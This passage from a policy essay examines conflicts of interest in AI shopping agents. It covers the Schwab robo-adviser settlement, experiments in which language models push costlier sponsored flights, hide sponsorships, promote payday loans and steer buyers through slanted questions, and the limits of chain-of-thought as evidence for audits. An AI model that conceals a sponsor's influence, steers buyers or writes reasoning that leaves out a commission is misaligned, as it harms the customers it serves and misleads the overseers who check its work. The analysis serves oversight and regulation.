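That compromise would work poorly for AI buying agents. A customer who meets a human producer can ask about the producer's pay and get an estimate, but someone who sends an AI agent to buy a policy may never have that conversation.

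### Schwab's cash and the limits of disclosure

An algorithm's settings can create a conflict of interest even when no salesperson is involved. In June 2022, three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about their robo-adviser, without admitting or denying the findings. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee. But its portfolios held part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

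According to the SEC, Schwab told clients between 2015 and 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. If a client has $100,000 in such a portfolio, 10% of it in cash, and the other investments return 5 percentage points more than the cash, she earns $500 a year less than she would if fully invested, though her statement shows no fee.

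A shopping agent's ranking could contain a similar setting. If a provider raised scores by 5% for every store that used its checkout, the agent would apply that preference to every purchase without any intention to favour anyone. An investigator with access to the system could find the setting and measure its effect, which is easier than establishing a salesman's motives.

The Schwab settlement was over misleading statements about the cash, and it did not forbid Schwab to hold cash or profit from it. A provider that read the case narrowly could keep a biased ranking and describe it accurately in its terms of service.

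In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics that would have gone further. It would have required brokers and advisers to examine the technologies they used to guide or predict investors' behaviour. If a conflict led the technology to put the firm's interest first, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it wouldn't have been enough. The SEC argued that these systems can learn what influences each investor and act on it at great speed and scale, and that investors couldn't use disclosures about something so complex and changeable.

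Two of the five SEC commissioners dissented from the proposal, and much of the industry objected to it. Critics thought its definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They also thought it broke with a long tradition in securities law, which generally lets an informed client accept a conflict. In June 2025 the SEC, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal along with 13 others.

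The critics were right about the definition. But informed consent requires the customer to understand what she is accepting, and the dispute was ultimately about whether investors could understand it. The withdrawal didn't settle that question, but experiments on sponsored recommendations now offer some evidence.

### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle conflicts between a customer's interests and those of the company that uses the model. In their seven scenarios, a model could recommend a costlier sponsored product, interrupt a purchase to promote a sponsor, praise a sponsor unfairly, hide a sponsorship, hide a flaw, promote a service the user doesn't need, or promote a harmful one.

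The main experiment used a flight-booking site. The researchers told each model which airlines were sponsors and asked it, for example, to "please prioritize" their flights. A customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

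In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, including Grok 4.1 Fast in every trial and GPT-5.1 in 81% to 94% of trials. The researchers then checked whether the models told the customer about the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the costlier sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsor's flight |
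|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings. Across all the models, 65% of these responses concealed the sponsorship, while 21% concealed the price. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these five to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast had the opposite pattern. Testing whether an agent discloses its provider's interests therefore reveals little about whether it resists them, so a regulator would need to test both.

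The models also treated customers differently according to their apparent income. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off, such as neurosurgeons and law-firm attorneys, and to 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was large for Gemini 3 Pro and almost absent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Letting the models reason first tended to widen it.

Part of that gap may have nothing to do with money. The well-off customers in the experiment were flying to concerts, retreats and holidays, while the others had urgent family or housing problems. A model might treat an emergency more carefully whatever the customer earns. A follow-up experiment separated the two by stating each customer's wealth and the size of the commission. Wu and colleagues fitted this model to the results:

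P(sponsored) = *σ*(*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. The coefficient *α* measures a general leaning towards the sponsor, *β* is the weight on the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and *γ* is the weight on the company's commission. An extra $700 is 3.5% of $20,000 but only 0.35% of $200,000, so a model with a high *β* protects the poorer customer more.

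Most models strongly preferred the sponsor overall, and their choices also varied with the customer's wealth. The size of the commission (1%, 10% or 20%) affected their choices less consistently. Some models already chose the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Still, naming a sponsor in the instructions seems to matter more than the amount it pays. If so, a cap on commissions would do little to remove the bias.

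An agent that spends more of a customer's money than it needs to breaches its duty to her, even if she is rich. Customers who could afford only the cheaper ticket were still recommended the more expensive sponsored one 21% of the time on average.

### Whether the models only followed orders

One objection is that the models did what the company asked. A travel site is free to promote its partners, and a human employee given the same guidelines would probably follow them too. On this view, the experiment measured whether the models followed instructions, which software usually should do.

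Wu and colleagues reply that their wording suggested a preference and left the decision to the model, and the wide variation between models supports this. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked ten models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, only when "necessary for the user's benefit". The user was in serious financial trouble. Nine of the models still promoted the loans at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in no more than 1% of trials. The instruction allowed the models to leave the lenders out, so obedience does little to excuse the nine that promoted them.

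The objection matters less in law than it first appears, because a provider that writes the instruction can't defend the result by pointing out that the model obeyed. If anything, the experiment shows how easily a provider can make an agent disloyal, since one polite sentence was enough for most models. The objection matters more for dividing blame between the provider that wrote the sentence and the developer that trained the model. It also points to a limit of the evidence, since the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and their results don't show that any real provider gives its agent similar ones. OpenAI, for one, says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

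The role that a provider assigns to its agent may also bias its recommendations. A study by Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the party for whom an AI shopping agent worked, according to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The study's title, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*, gives the main finding. This suggests that telling the agent it works for the buyer could be a simple remedy.

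When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less often, but most didn't stop completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time after this instruction, well above their usual rates. A provider would have to test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

### Asking for a table first

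Buyers may be able to protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added a user request of about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation.

| Models | Recommended the sponsored flight | After the request for a table |
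|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | 46.9% | 1.0% |
| Two OpenAI models | 53.0% | 0% |

That is a very large effect for one sentence. In this version of the test, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while the unsponsored flight cost $500 to $700 and had a similar schedule. Once a model has put those prices side by side in a table, it can hardly recommend the expensive flight without contradicting the table.

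The rates depend on how researchers run the test. In an early version, the model that graded the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%. Maier and colleagues corrected this before producing the figures above. The large drop after the request for a table is harder to explain as a grading error, because they graded both conditions the same way.

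But the request helps only buyers who know to make it, and those who delegate a purchase in one sentence are the least likely to know. Providers should be responsible instead, and they could add the same step to every purchase. Even then, the table can compare only products the agent has found, so it can't correct for a restricted search.

### Steering by question

A provider can also influence a choice before any comparison begins, by deciding what the agent asks the buyer. In Li's example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery score, but Pair A is much better on one other feature and Pair B is much more comfortable. The agent asks the buyer whether comfort or battery life matters more. She truthfully answers "comfort", so the agent picks B. But she may care most about the feature on which A is better, which the agent never asked about.

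Li tested this on 40 simulated cases with invented preferences. One model generated a question, a simulated buyer answered honestly, and a second model call chose a product without being told who the sponsor was.

| Instruction to the model asking the question | Sponsored product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The same, with a mention that the platform benefits from one product | 40% |
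| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The targeted questions led to a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none. In a sample of 20 of these conversations, an AI judge found every final recommendation consistent with what the buyer had said. A regulator would have difficulty detecting this bias from the record, because the choice looks honest and the bias comes from a question the agent didn't ask.

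These results show what is possible rather than what providers do. Mentioning the platform's interest changed nothing, and only an explicit instruction to hide the rival's strength did harm. All the cases followed one simple template. But the experiment does show that keeping the sponsor's name from the model that makes the final choice won't protect the buyer if another part of the system has the name and controls the questions.

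### What people notice

Unlike those experiments, which all measured software, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how 2,012 people respond. Each participant chose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chat with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

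| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. A better position on the page had little effect on people, but persuasion nearly tripled the sponsored share compared with search. Telling the model to hide its purpose made it less persuasive but much harder to detect.

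The fourth row comes closest to testing disclosure directly. The warning and labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly range from no change to a drop of about 12 points. Even a 12-point drop would leave the sponsored share near 49%, far above the 27% found when the chat simply showed sponsored books first.

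The experiment doesn't show that persuasion harmed anyone. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the sponsored books were no worse on average. People who had faced persuasion were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead, although roughly 5% of them switched to the dollar after learning about the sponsorship. The stakes were also low, and people might read a label more carefully when choosing insurance than a free novel. But a seller may well pay for promotion because its product is worse or more expensive, and then the same persuasion would cost buyers money.

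### Which conflicts disclosure can cure

Disclosure helps when buyers can act on it. Labelling the ads beside ChatGPT's answers works reasonably well, because buyers can ignore the ads and still use the answers. But that depends on the agent ignoring the ads too, and a label doesn't protect buyers if the agent can buy the advertised product without asking them.

Disclosure can also deal with a fee that is the same for every option. If a provider earns $10 whichever policy the agent picks, disclosing the $10 lets the buyer judge what the service costs. The provider still earns more if she buys a policy than if she doesn't, so the agent must remain willing to advise against buying.

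Disclosure can partly fix the problem of a restricted search. If the agent says "I searched only insurers that pay us," the 68-year-old has a reason to look elsewhere, and for a costly policy she might. But unless the agent names an alternative, she has to do the work she delegated. The brokers' rule is better here because it requires more than disclosure.

Ordinary disclosure fails when payments differ between products. If an agent recommends Policy B, "We may earn a commission" doesn't help the buyer compare it with a policy she has never seen. A useful notice would read "Policy B pays us $35, and Policy C gives the same cover for $15 less." But a provider willing to display that notice would have little reason to choose B, and a provider that left C out of the search couldn't write it.

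The provider therefore has to remove these conflicts before the agent chooses. It could pass the commission on to the buyer. With the $35 refunded, Policy B costs her $105 and becomes a better buy than Policy C at $125. The provider would then have to earn its money from a subscription or a flat fee. Many US states restrict such refunds on insurance, so this would be easier to do for televisions and groceries. Alternatively, the provider could negotiate the same fee from every seller and keep sponsors' names away from every part of the system that searches, asks questions or ranks.

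Hidden persuasion and slanted questions should be forbidden outright. Qiu and Mei point out that people can't discount an influence they don't perceive, and an agent couldn't explain in a short notice which question it left out. The securities rules already ban some sales contests.

The case for eliminating conflicts of interest is stronger when an agent can buy without asking, because the buyer can then read a notice only when she sets the agent up. At that point neither she nor the provider knows which products will be on offer or what each seller will pay. General consent given months earlier is a weak basis for letting the provider keep $35 on a policy she never saw, so the provider of such an agent should receive no payments that vary with what the agent chooses.

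## What must be recorded about each purchase

A regulator can enforce limits on commissions only if it can find out which products an agent considered and how much the agent's provider would have earned from each. A receipt doesn't show either of these. Human sellers of investments and insurance must keep more than receipts, but the rules differ on whether they must record why they recommended a product.

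### What human sellers must record

When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it also amended two record-keeping rules for brokers. Rule 17a-3(a)(35) requires a firm to record all the information it collects from or gives to a retail customer to comply with the regulation, including information the customer gives aloud. The firm must also record which of its people, if any, is responsible for the customer's account. Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to keep these records for at least six years after the account closes or the information changes, whichever comes first.

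Neither rule requires a broker to write down the basis for each recommendation. The SEC confirmed this when several firms and trade groups asked, because it didn't want to make firms create "extensive new and potentially duplicative records" for every recommendation. Brokers don't have to keep comparisons between products either, since the regulation applies to the recommendations they make and not to those they only consider.

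A firm must still be able to show that it had a reasonable basis for each recommendation. The SEC expects the firm to explain in broad terms how it decides what is in its customers' best interests, and how it applied that process to the recommendation in question. The agency suggests writing down the basis when a product is complex, or when a recommendation seems to conflict with the customer's objectives.

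Model Regulation 275, the states' rule for annuities, is stricter. Georgia's version, which Justia publishes, requires the producer to record in writing every recommendation and its basis at the time of the recommendation or sale. If a customer withholds information about herself, the producer must have her sign a statement that she has done so and understands the consequences. He must also get a signed acknowledgement from any customer who buys an annuity he didn't recommend, stating that he didn't recommend it.

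In the European Union, the main directive on investment services, MiFID II, requires an adviser to give a retail client a written suitability statement, normally before the transaction. The statement sets out the advice and explains how it meets her preferences, objectives and other characteristics. This lets her spot a mistake before she buys, whereas a note in the producer's files usually helps her only after something has gone wrong.

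### What an agent should record

The SEC's reasons for not requiring brokers to write down the basis for each recommendation are much weaker for AI agents. If a broker's time costs $60 an hour, ten minutes of writing adds $10 to each recommendation. An agent that compares three policies has already produced most of the record, and the provider only has to keep it.

A broker asked about a sale two years later can also try to remember it, but an agent has only what its provider has stored. If the provider later asks the model to explain the purchase, it will get a new explanation, perhaps from a newer model with different instructions. By then, prices and product pages will have changed, and whether a choice met a best-interest duty depends on what the agent could have known at the time of the purchase.

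An agent's record should therefore cover the whole path from request to approval. For the 68-year-old's travel insurance, it might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Her request | "Buy insurance for my $4,000 trip," with the date and time |
| Facts used, and their source | Aged 68 (her account); needs cover for an existing illness (her answer to the agent's question) |
| Where the agent searched | Six insurers; a seventh blocked it |
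| Options and prices at that time | Policy A, $90; Policy B, $140; Policy C, $125; a saved copy of each policy's wording |
| Payments to the provider | $35 on Policy B, nothing on the others |
| Software | Versions of the model, the provider's instructions and the ranking settings |
| Reason for the choice | A excludes existing illnesses, and C gives the same cover as B for $15 less |
| Her approval | She saw C, with B as the closest alternative, and approved C |

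Suppose the agent had bought Policy B instead. The record would help a reviewer tell carelessness from disloyalty. If Policy C is missing from the list of options, the search failed, and the third row may show whether the provider had left out insurers that pay no commission. If Policy C is on the list but the agent passed it over, the reviewer would want to know whether the $35 influenced the choice.

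The software row replaces the SEC's requirement to name the responsible person. A reviewer needs to know exactly which instructions the agent had, because one sentence in them can make it favor a sponsor. The provider can store each version of the instructions once and put the version number in every record. If the provider uses another company's model, it will also need that company to identify each version of the model, since an unannounced update could change how the agent chooses.

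The payments row should include money that goes to other companies. Georgia's annuity rule applies to every producer who materially influenced a recommendation and earned direct compensation from it, even one who never dealt with the customer. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a product-search tool that returns affiliate links. The provider may not know how much the tool's operator earns from a link, but it can record that the link was an affiliate link.

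An agent buying a $12 bottle of detergent doesn't need to save a copy of every product page. It can record just the request, the prices of a few alternatives, the payments and the choice. It should record the payments however small the purchase, because small overcharges add up.

### What a purchase mandate proves

Payment companies are already building a different kind of record called a purchase mandate, a signed digital record of what the buyer authorised the agent to buy and within what limits. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. One detailed public scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard led by Google. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.

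Under this version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the store that the agent may buy this particular order, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for it. When the buyer is present, the process works as follows:

1. The insurer sends the agent a signed checkout that states the policy and the price.
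2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software. No language model may control this screen, so the agent can't change what the buyer sees.
3. The buyer approves and signs both mandates. They contain a hash of the checkout, which is a short code calculated from its contents, so any later change to the policy or price would show.
4. The payment companies check the payment mandate and the insurer checks the checkout mandate. Both return receipts.

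If the buyer won't be present, she signs a set of limits in advance, such as "trip insurance, up to $150". The signed limits include the agent's own key, which the agent later uses to sign the finished order. The insurer and the payment companies check that the order falls within the limits. AP2 recommends that this authorisation expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids the agent to present another one unless the agent has received a rejection for the last.

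The mandates and receipts together are good evidence of what each party approved. They would help settle a dispute in which a buyer denies placing an order or a store charges more than the buyer agreed to pay. But AP2 lets the companies that check a signature rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the buyer's own credential. The evidence of the buyer's consent then seems to depend on the provider, whose own conduct may be in dispute.

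Visa and Mastercard have related schemes that help establish who is buying and with whose card. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an agent signs its messages so that a store can tell it from other automated traffic. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives each agent its own token to use in place of the card number.

None of this shows that a purchase suits the buyer. A mandate for trip insurance up to $150 would allow all three policies. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the buyer wants.

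A more detailed mandate would help a little. Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2 as long as they define exactly how to check them, and a limit such as "must cover existing illnesses" would rule out Policy A. Policy B would still pass, because the insurer that sells it checks only its own order and has no way of knowing that Policy C exists. A $130 limit would exclude Policy B, but the buyer would have little reason to choose that figure unless she already knew about Policy C.

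A signed mandate is evidence that the buyer approved the purchase, and it belongs in the last row of the agent's record. Providers shouldn't treat it as proof that she got what she needed, since signed consent forms didn't protect Kenneth Krull, the mutual-fund broker. The record should carry the mandate's transaction number so that an investigator can match the record to the mandate.

### What the EU's logging rules cover

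The EU's AI Act requires only the AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep logs. The Act's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Providers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

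These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if their design later changes significantly.

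The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not shopping. The closest entry covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would count accident and sickness cover as health insurance, so a system that prices the medical part of a travel policy might be high-risk. An agent that only chooses between finished policies does no such pricing. The draft also excludes software that assesses whether a product suits a customer from the credit-scoring entry, as long as the software plays no part in judging the customer's creditworthiness. EU law could therefore require logs from the system that prices the insurance but not from the agent that chooses it.

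Even a high-risk agent could keep the required logs without recording what a best-interest duty would need. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and doesn't mention rejected options or commissions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls also miss many failures in how people delegate to AI systems and oversee them. For example, a log might show that a buyer tapped "approve" at 10:06 but not what was on her screen.

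### Storage, privacy and access

Storage costs very little. Suppose a record with saved copies of three policies takes up 3 megabytes, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Keeping the record for six years would cost 0.003 gigabytes × $0.02 × 72 months, or less than half a cent.

Privacy is a more serious concern. One firm told the SEC that keeping all the information it collected from customers would increase privacy and cybersecurity risks. The SEC replied that the suitability rule already required brokers to seek the same kinds of information, so they should already have procedures to protect it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that has never sold securities and whose agent can read a buyer's email.

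The provider can reduce the risk by recording only the fact that affected the choice, such as "needs cover for an existing illness". The provider should still record where the fact came from, because otherwise nobody could check whether the agent had guessed it.

Providers should keep a purchase record longer when a bad choice could take longer to notice. The brokers' six-year period makes sense for long-held investments. Someone who buys an annual travel policy may discover a bad exclusion in the eleventh month, and a provider that deleted its records after six months would have nothing to show her. A detergent buyer would usually need the record for only a few months.

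A regulator looking for patterns of steering needs data for longer, but it rarely needs to know who the buyers were. Once the period for complaints has passed, the provider could delete names and health facts and keep the options, prices, payments and choices. An unusual set of purchases can still identify someone, so these records shouldn't be public.

The buyer should be able to read her whole record in plain language, except perhaps the full text of the provider's instructions, which a regulator could inspect instead. The provider's compliance staff need access, but its advertising team doesn't. Sellers should see as little as possible, because an insurer that learned of a buyer's $150 limit would have less reason to quote her $125. AP2 similarly requires the agent to reveal only the parts of the buyer's advance limits needed to check the order.

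### Altered and self-serving records

A provider under investigation has a motive to change its records. Brokers must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail of every change. A provider could get similar protection by linking its records with hashes:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the newest record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous one, and *H* is the function that calculates the new hash from them. If someone later adds a $35 payment to record 500, or removes one, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The provider could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. That body can't learn anything useful about the purchases from the hash, but it can be used later to check whether the records up to that date have changed. To delete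 personal details later without breaking the chain, the provider would have to keep them in a separate file and include only their hash in the record.

This method can't stop a provider from recording something misleading in the first place. Insurance regulators faced this problem with the form that customers sign when they withhold information. In 2019, consumer advocates including Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice asked regulators to keep sellers from misusing the form, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What If Annuity Prospects Hate All Those Questions* (2019). Industry groups wanted flexibility for customers who had already decided online what they wanted and were in a hurry or valued their privacy.

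Many people who use buying agents will fit that description. The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Consumer Refusal To Provide Information*, the state's version of the form, at least opens with an instruction not to sign unless you have read and understood it. An agent could collect the same waiver with a "skip" button. Its record should therefore include each question as the buyer saw it, and regulators should compare refusal rates. If 40% of one provider's customers skip the health question and only 5% of another's do, the first provider has probably made the question too easy to skip or too unpleasant to answer.

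The stated reason for a choice is the easiest part of the record to slant, because a provider could instruct the model to write reasons that would satisfy a regulator. The other entries should come directly from their sources, with prices taken from saved pages and payments from the provider's accounts. A reviewer can then check the reason against them. If the agent says it bought Policy B for the 24-hour helpline, but the saved policy wording shows that Policy C has one too, the helpline does not explain why it chose B over C. Even a reason that passes this check may not be what led the model to its choice.

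## How to check the reasoning behind an agent's choice

A brokerage can't observe why its brokers recommend what they do, so it supervises them through their records and results. FINRA's *GenAI* says Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. A licensed supervisor must review the firm's transactions and leave written evidence of the review, and the firm must inspect its offices regularly. Under Model Regulation 275, an insurer must review every recommendation before it issues an annuity, though software may do the first review and refer only some sales to a person. The insurer must also look for violations, for example by surveying customers or interviewing the people who sell its annuities, and may check only a sample.

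Supervisors can't read everything closely, so they combine exception reports with random samples of files. An exception report lists the accounts or sales that cross a threshold, such as the 15 trades a month that were supposed to trigger Dean Witter's computer. It includes only the kinds of problems that someone thought to define. A random sample can include unexpected problems, but it has to be large to be likely to include rare ones. If 2% of sales are bad, a supervisor who reads 50 files has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and needs to read 149 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the supervisor can recognize a bad sale from its file.

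Both methods would work for buying agents. An auditor can also give an agent the same purchase request 400 times, erasing its memory after each run and changing only the commission. A supervisor can't run this test on a human broker. The test matters because an agent's own account of its reasons is weak evidence.

### What FINRA and the SEC have said about AI

FINRA says its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check the outputs for errors and bias. For AI agents, it adds that firms may need to decide where a person should oversee the agent and how to track what the agent does. It also warns that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward in training could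 lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors.

In January 2026, the FINRA executive Ruppert wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". His post created no new requirements, but the law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that a brokerage's obligations still "shift materially" once an AI system can act instead of only producing text. That seems a fair reading of how existing rules apply, but it is the firm's interpretation.

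The SEC has also relied on existing duties, and in fiscal 2027 its examiners will check whether firms' use of AI is consistent with them (Randall, 2026, *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask*). In a survey that Randall cites, about 72% of investment advisers had increased their compliance testing of AI. The examiners will also review how brokers evaluate alternatives and weigh costs under Regulation Best Interest (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). The SEC plans to use AI in its own examinations to supplement examiners' judgement rather than replace it (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*).

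These statements apply only to financial firms, not to a company whose agent buys televisions. FINRA's suggestions also focus more on what to log and review than on how to find out why an agent made a particular choice.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text much as they generate the answer, so it may not mention everything that influenced the choice, and a reviewer can't treat it as a log of the decision. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a 2020 definition under which written reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasoning can be unfaithful because it gives a reason that wasn't the real one or because it leaves out something that mattered. Omission is the bigger worry with commissions,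 because a statement such as "Policy B has a 24-hour helpline" can be true and still leave out the $35 commission.

To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that favours one answer, such as a claim that an expert chose it. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that models' reasoning never mentioned features that systematically influenced their answers.

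Newer reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing, do better but not reliably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that such models often acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were substantially more faithful than models without such training. But their study used only one kind of hint, which tested whether the model went along with the user's opinion.

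Another kind of experiment alters the model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. As *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains, if the model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it may not have needed the reasoning. An auditor could similarly insert "Policy C excludes existing illnesses" into an agent's notes. If the agent still buys Policy C for the 68-year-old, the notes probably didn't determine the choice.

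### Why it is still worth reading

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in this sense. There is a good case for this. A hint like "an expert chose B" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down, but comparing the exclusions in 20 insurance policies takes many steps, and a model that works through them in writing leaves intermediate results that an auditor can check. As its title indicates, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* links the causal role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

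Unfortunately, a preference for a sponsor is more like the simple hint than the long comparison, because a single sentence in the instructions made most models in the sponsored-flight experiment favour the sponsor.

Even so, a provider that reads the reasoning behind thousands of purchases may find an influence that it would miss by reading the reasoning behind one. Suppose commissions change 10% of an agent's choices, and the commission appears in the agent's reasoning in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. If the commission doesn't appear in the reasoning behind one purchase, the chance that it changed that purchase falls only from 10% to about 8%. But among 20 purchases that the commission did change, there is a 99% chance that it appears in the reasoning at least once.

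This calculation assumes that the model has an independent 20% chance of mentioning the influence in each purchase. If the model never writes about some kind of influence, reading more of its reasoning won't reveal it. *Lie to Me* describes research showing that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that some model families' reasoning is much easier to monitor than others'.

An auditor should treat any mention of the commission as a strong reason to investigate, but should take very little reassurance from its absence. The auditor should read the model's reasoning as well as its explanation to the buyer, since the two can diverge, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses. The provider also shouldn't train the model to avoid mentioning commissions, because that could remove the mentions without improving the choices, and the auditor would lose one of the few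 direct signs of steering.

### An audit in five steps

The most reliable way to find out whether a fact affected an agent's choice is to change the fact and have the agent choose again.

1. **Reconstruct the decision.** Load the purchase record and the same version of the model into a copy of the system that can't place real orders. If the developer has retired that version, the auditor can test only its successor, which may behave differently.
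2. **Repeat it without changes.** An agent may choose differently when nothing has changed, as Bakshi and colleagues found when they sent models the same prompt twice. Without this baseline, the auditor could mistake random variation for steering.
3. **Change one fact at a time.** Changing a fact that should matter, such as the buyer's heart condition, shows whether the agent takes it into account. Changing a fact that shouldn't matter, such as a commission or the order of products on the page, shows whether it has an improper effect.
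4. **Compare many buyers.** Check whether people with similar needs got similar products, and whether sellers that pay the provider win more often than price and quality would explain. A surrogate model like Ross and Lo's can show which facts about the buyers best predict the agent's choices.
5. **Have a person review the outliers.** These include the largest overpayments and any purchase that lacks something the buyer said she needed. The reviewer should also read a random sample of ordinary purchases, and should decide which product suits the buyer before seeing the agent's explanation, which might otherwise persuade her.

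In the third step, the auditor has to change the commission everywhere it appears, which may include the provider's instructions, the ranking settings and the data that a search tool returns. The auditor also has to rerun the whole process, with a simulated buyer answering the agent's questions, because slanted questions like those in Li's experiment can steer a purchase too. If the developer trained a preference for a seller into the model, removing the commission won't remove that preference. The auditor can detect it by swapping the sellers' names and checking whether the agent's choice follows the name or the product.

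The last step requires relatively little labour. If a provider's agent makes a million purchases a month and the audit flags 0.1% of them, a person has 1,000 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that takes 167 hours a month, or about one full-time job.

### A worked test

Suppose an auditor runs the 68-year-old's insurance request 400 times in each of four versions. Policy A excludes her heart condition, and Policy B gives the same cover as Policy C but costs $15 more. These counts are invented.

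| Version | Bought A | Bought B | Bought C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with B paying the provider $35 | 8 | 62 | 330 |
| No commission | 8 | 34 | 358 |
| Original with the page order reversed | 9 | 66 | 325 |
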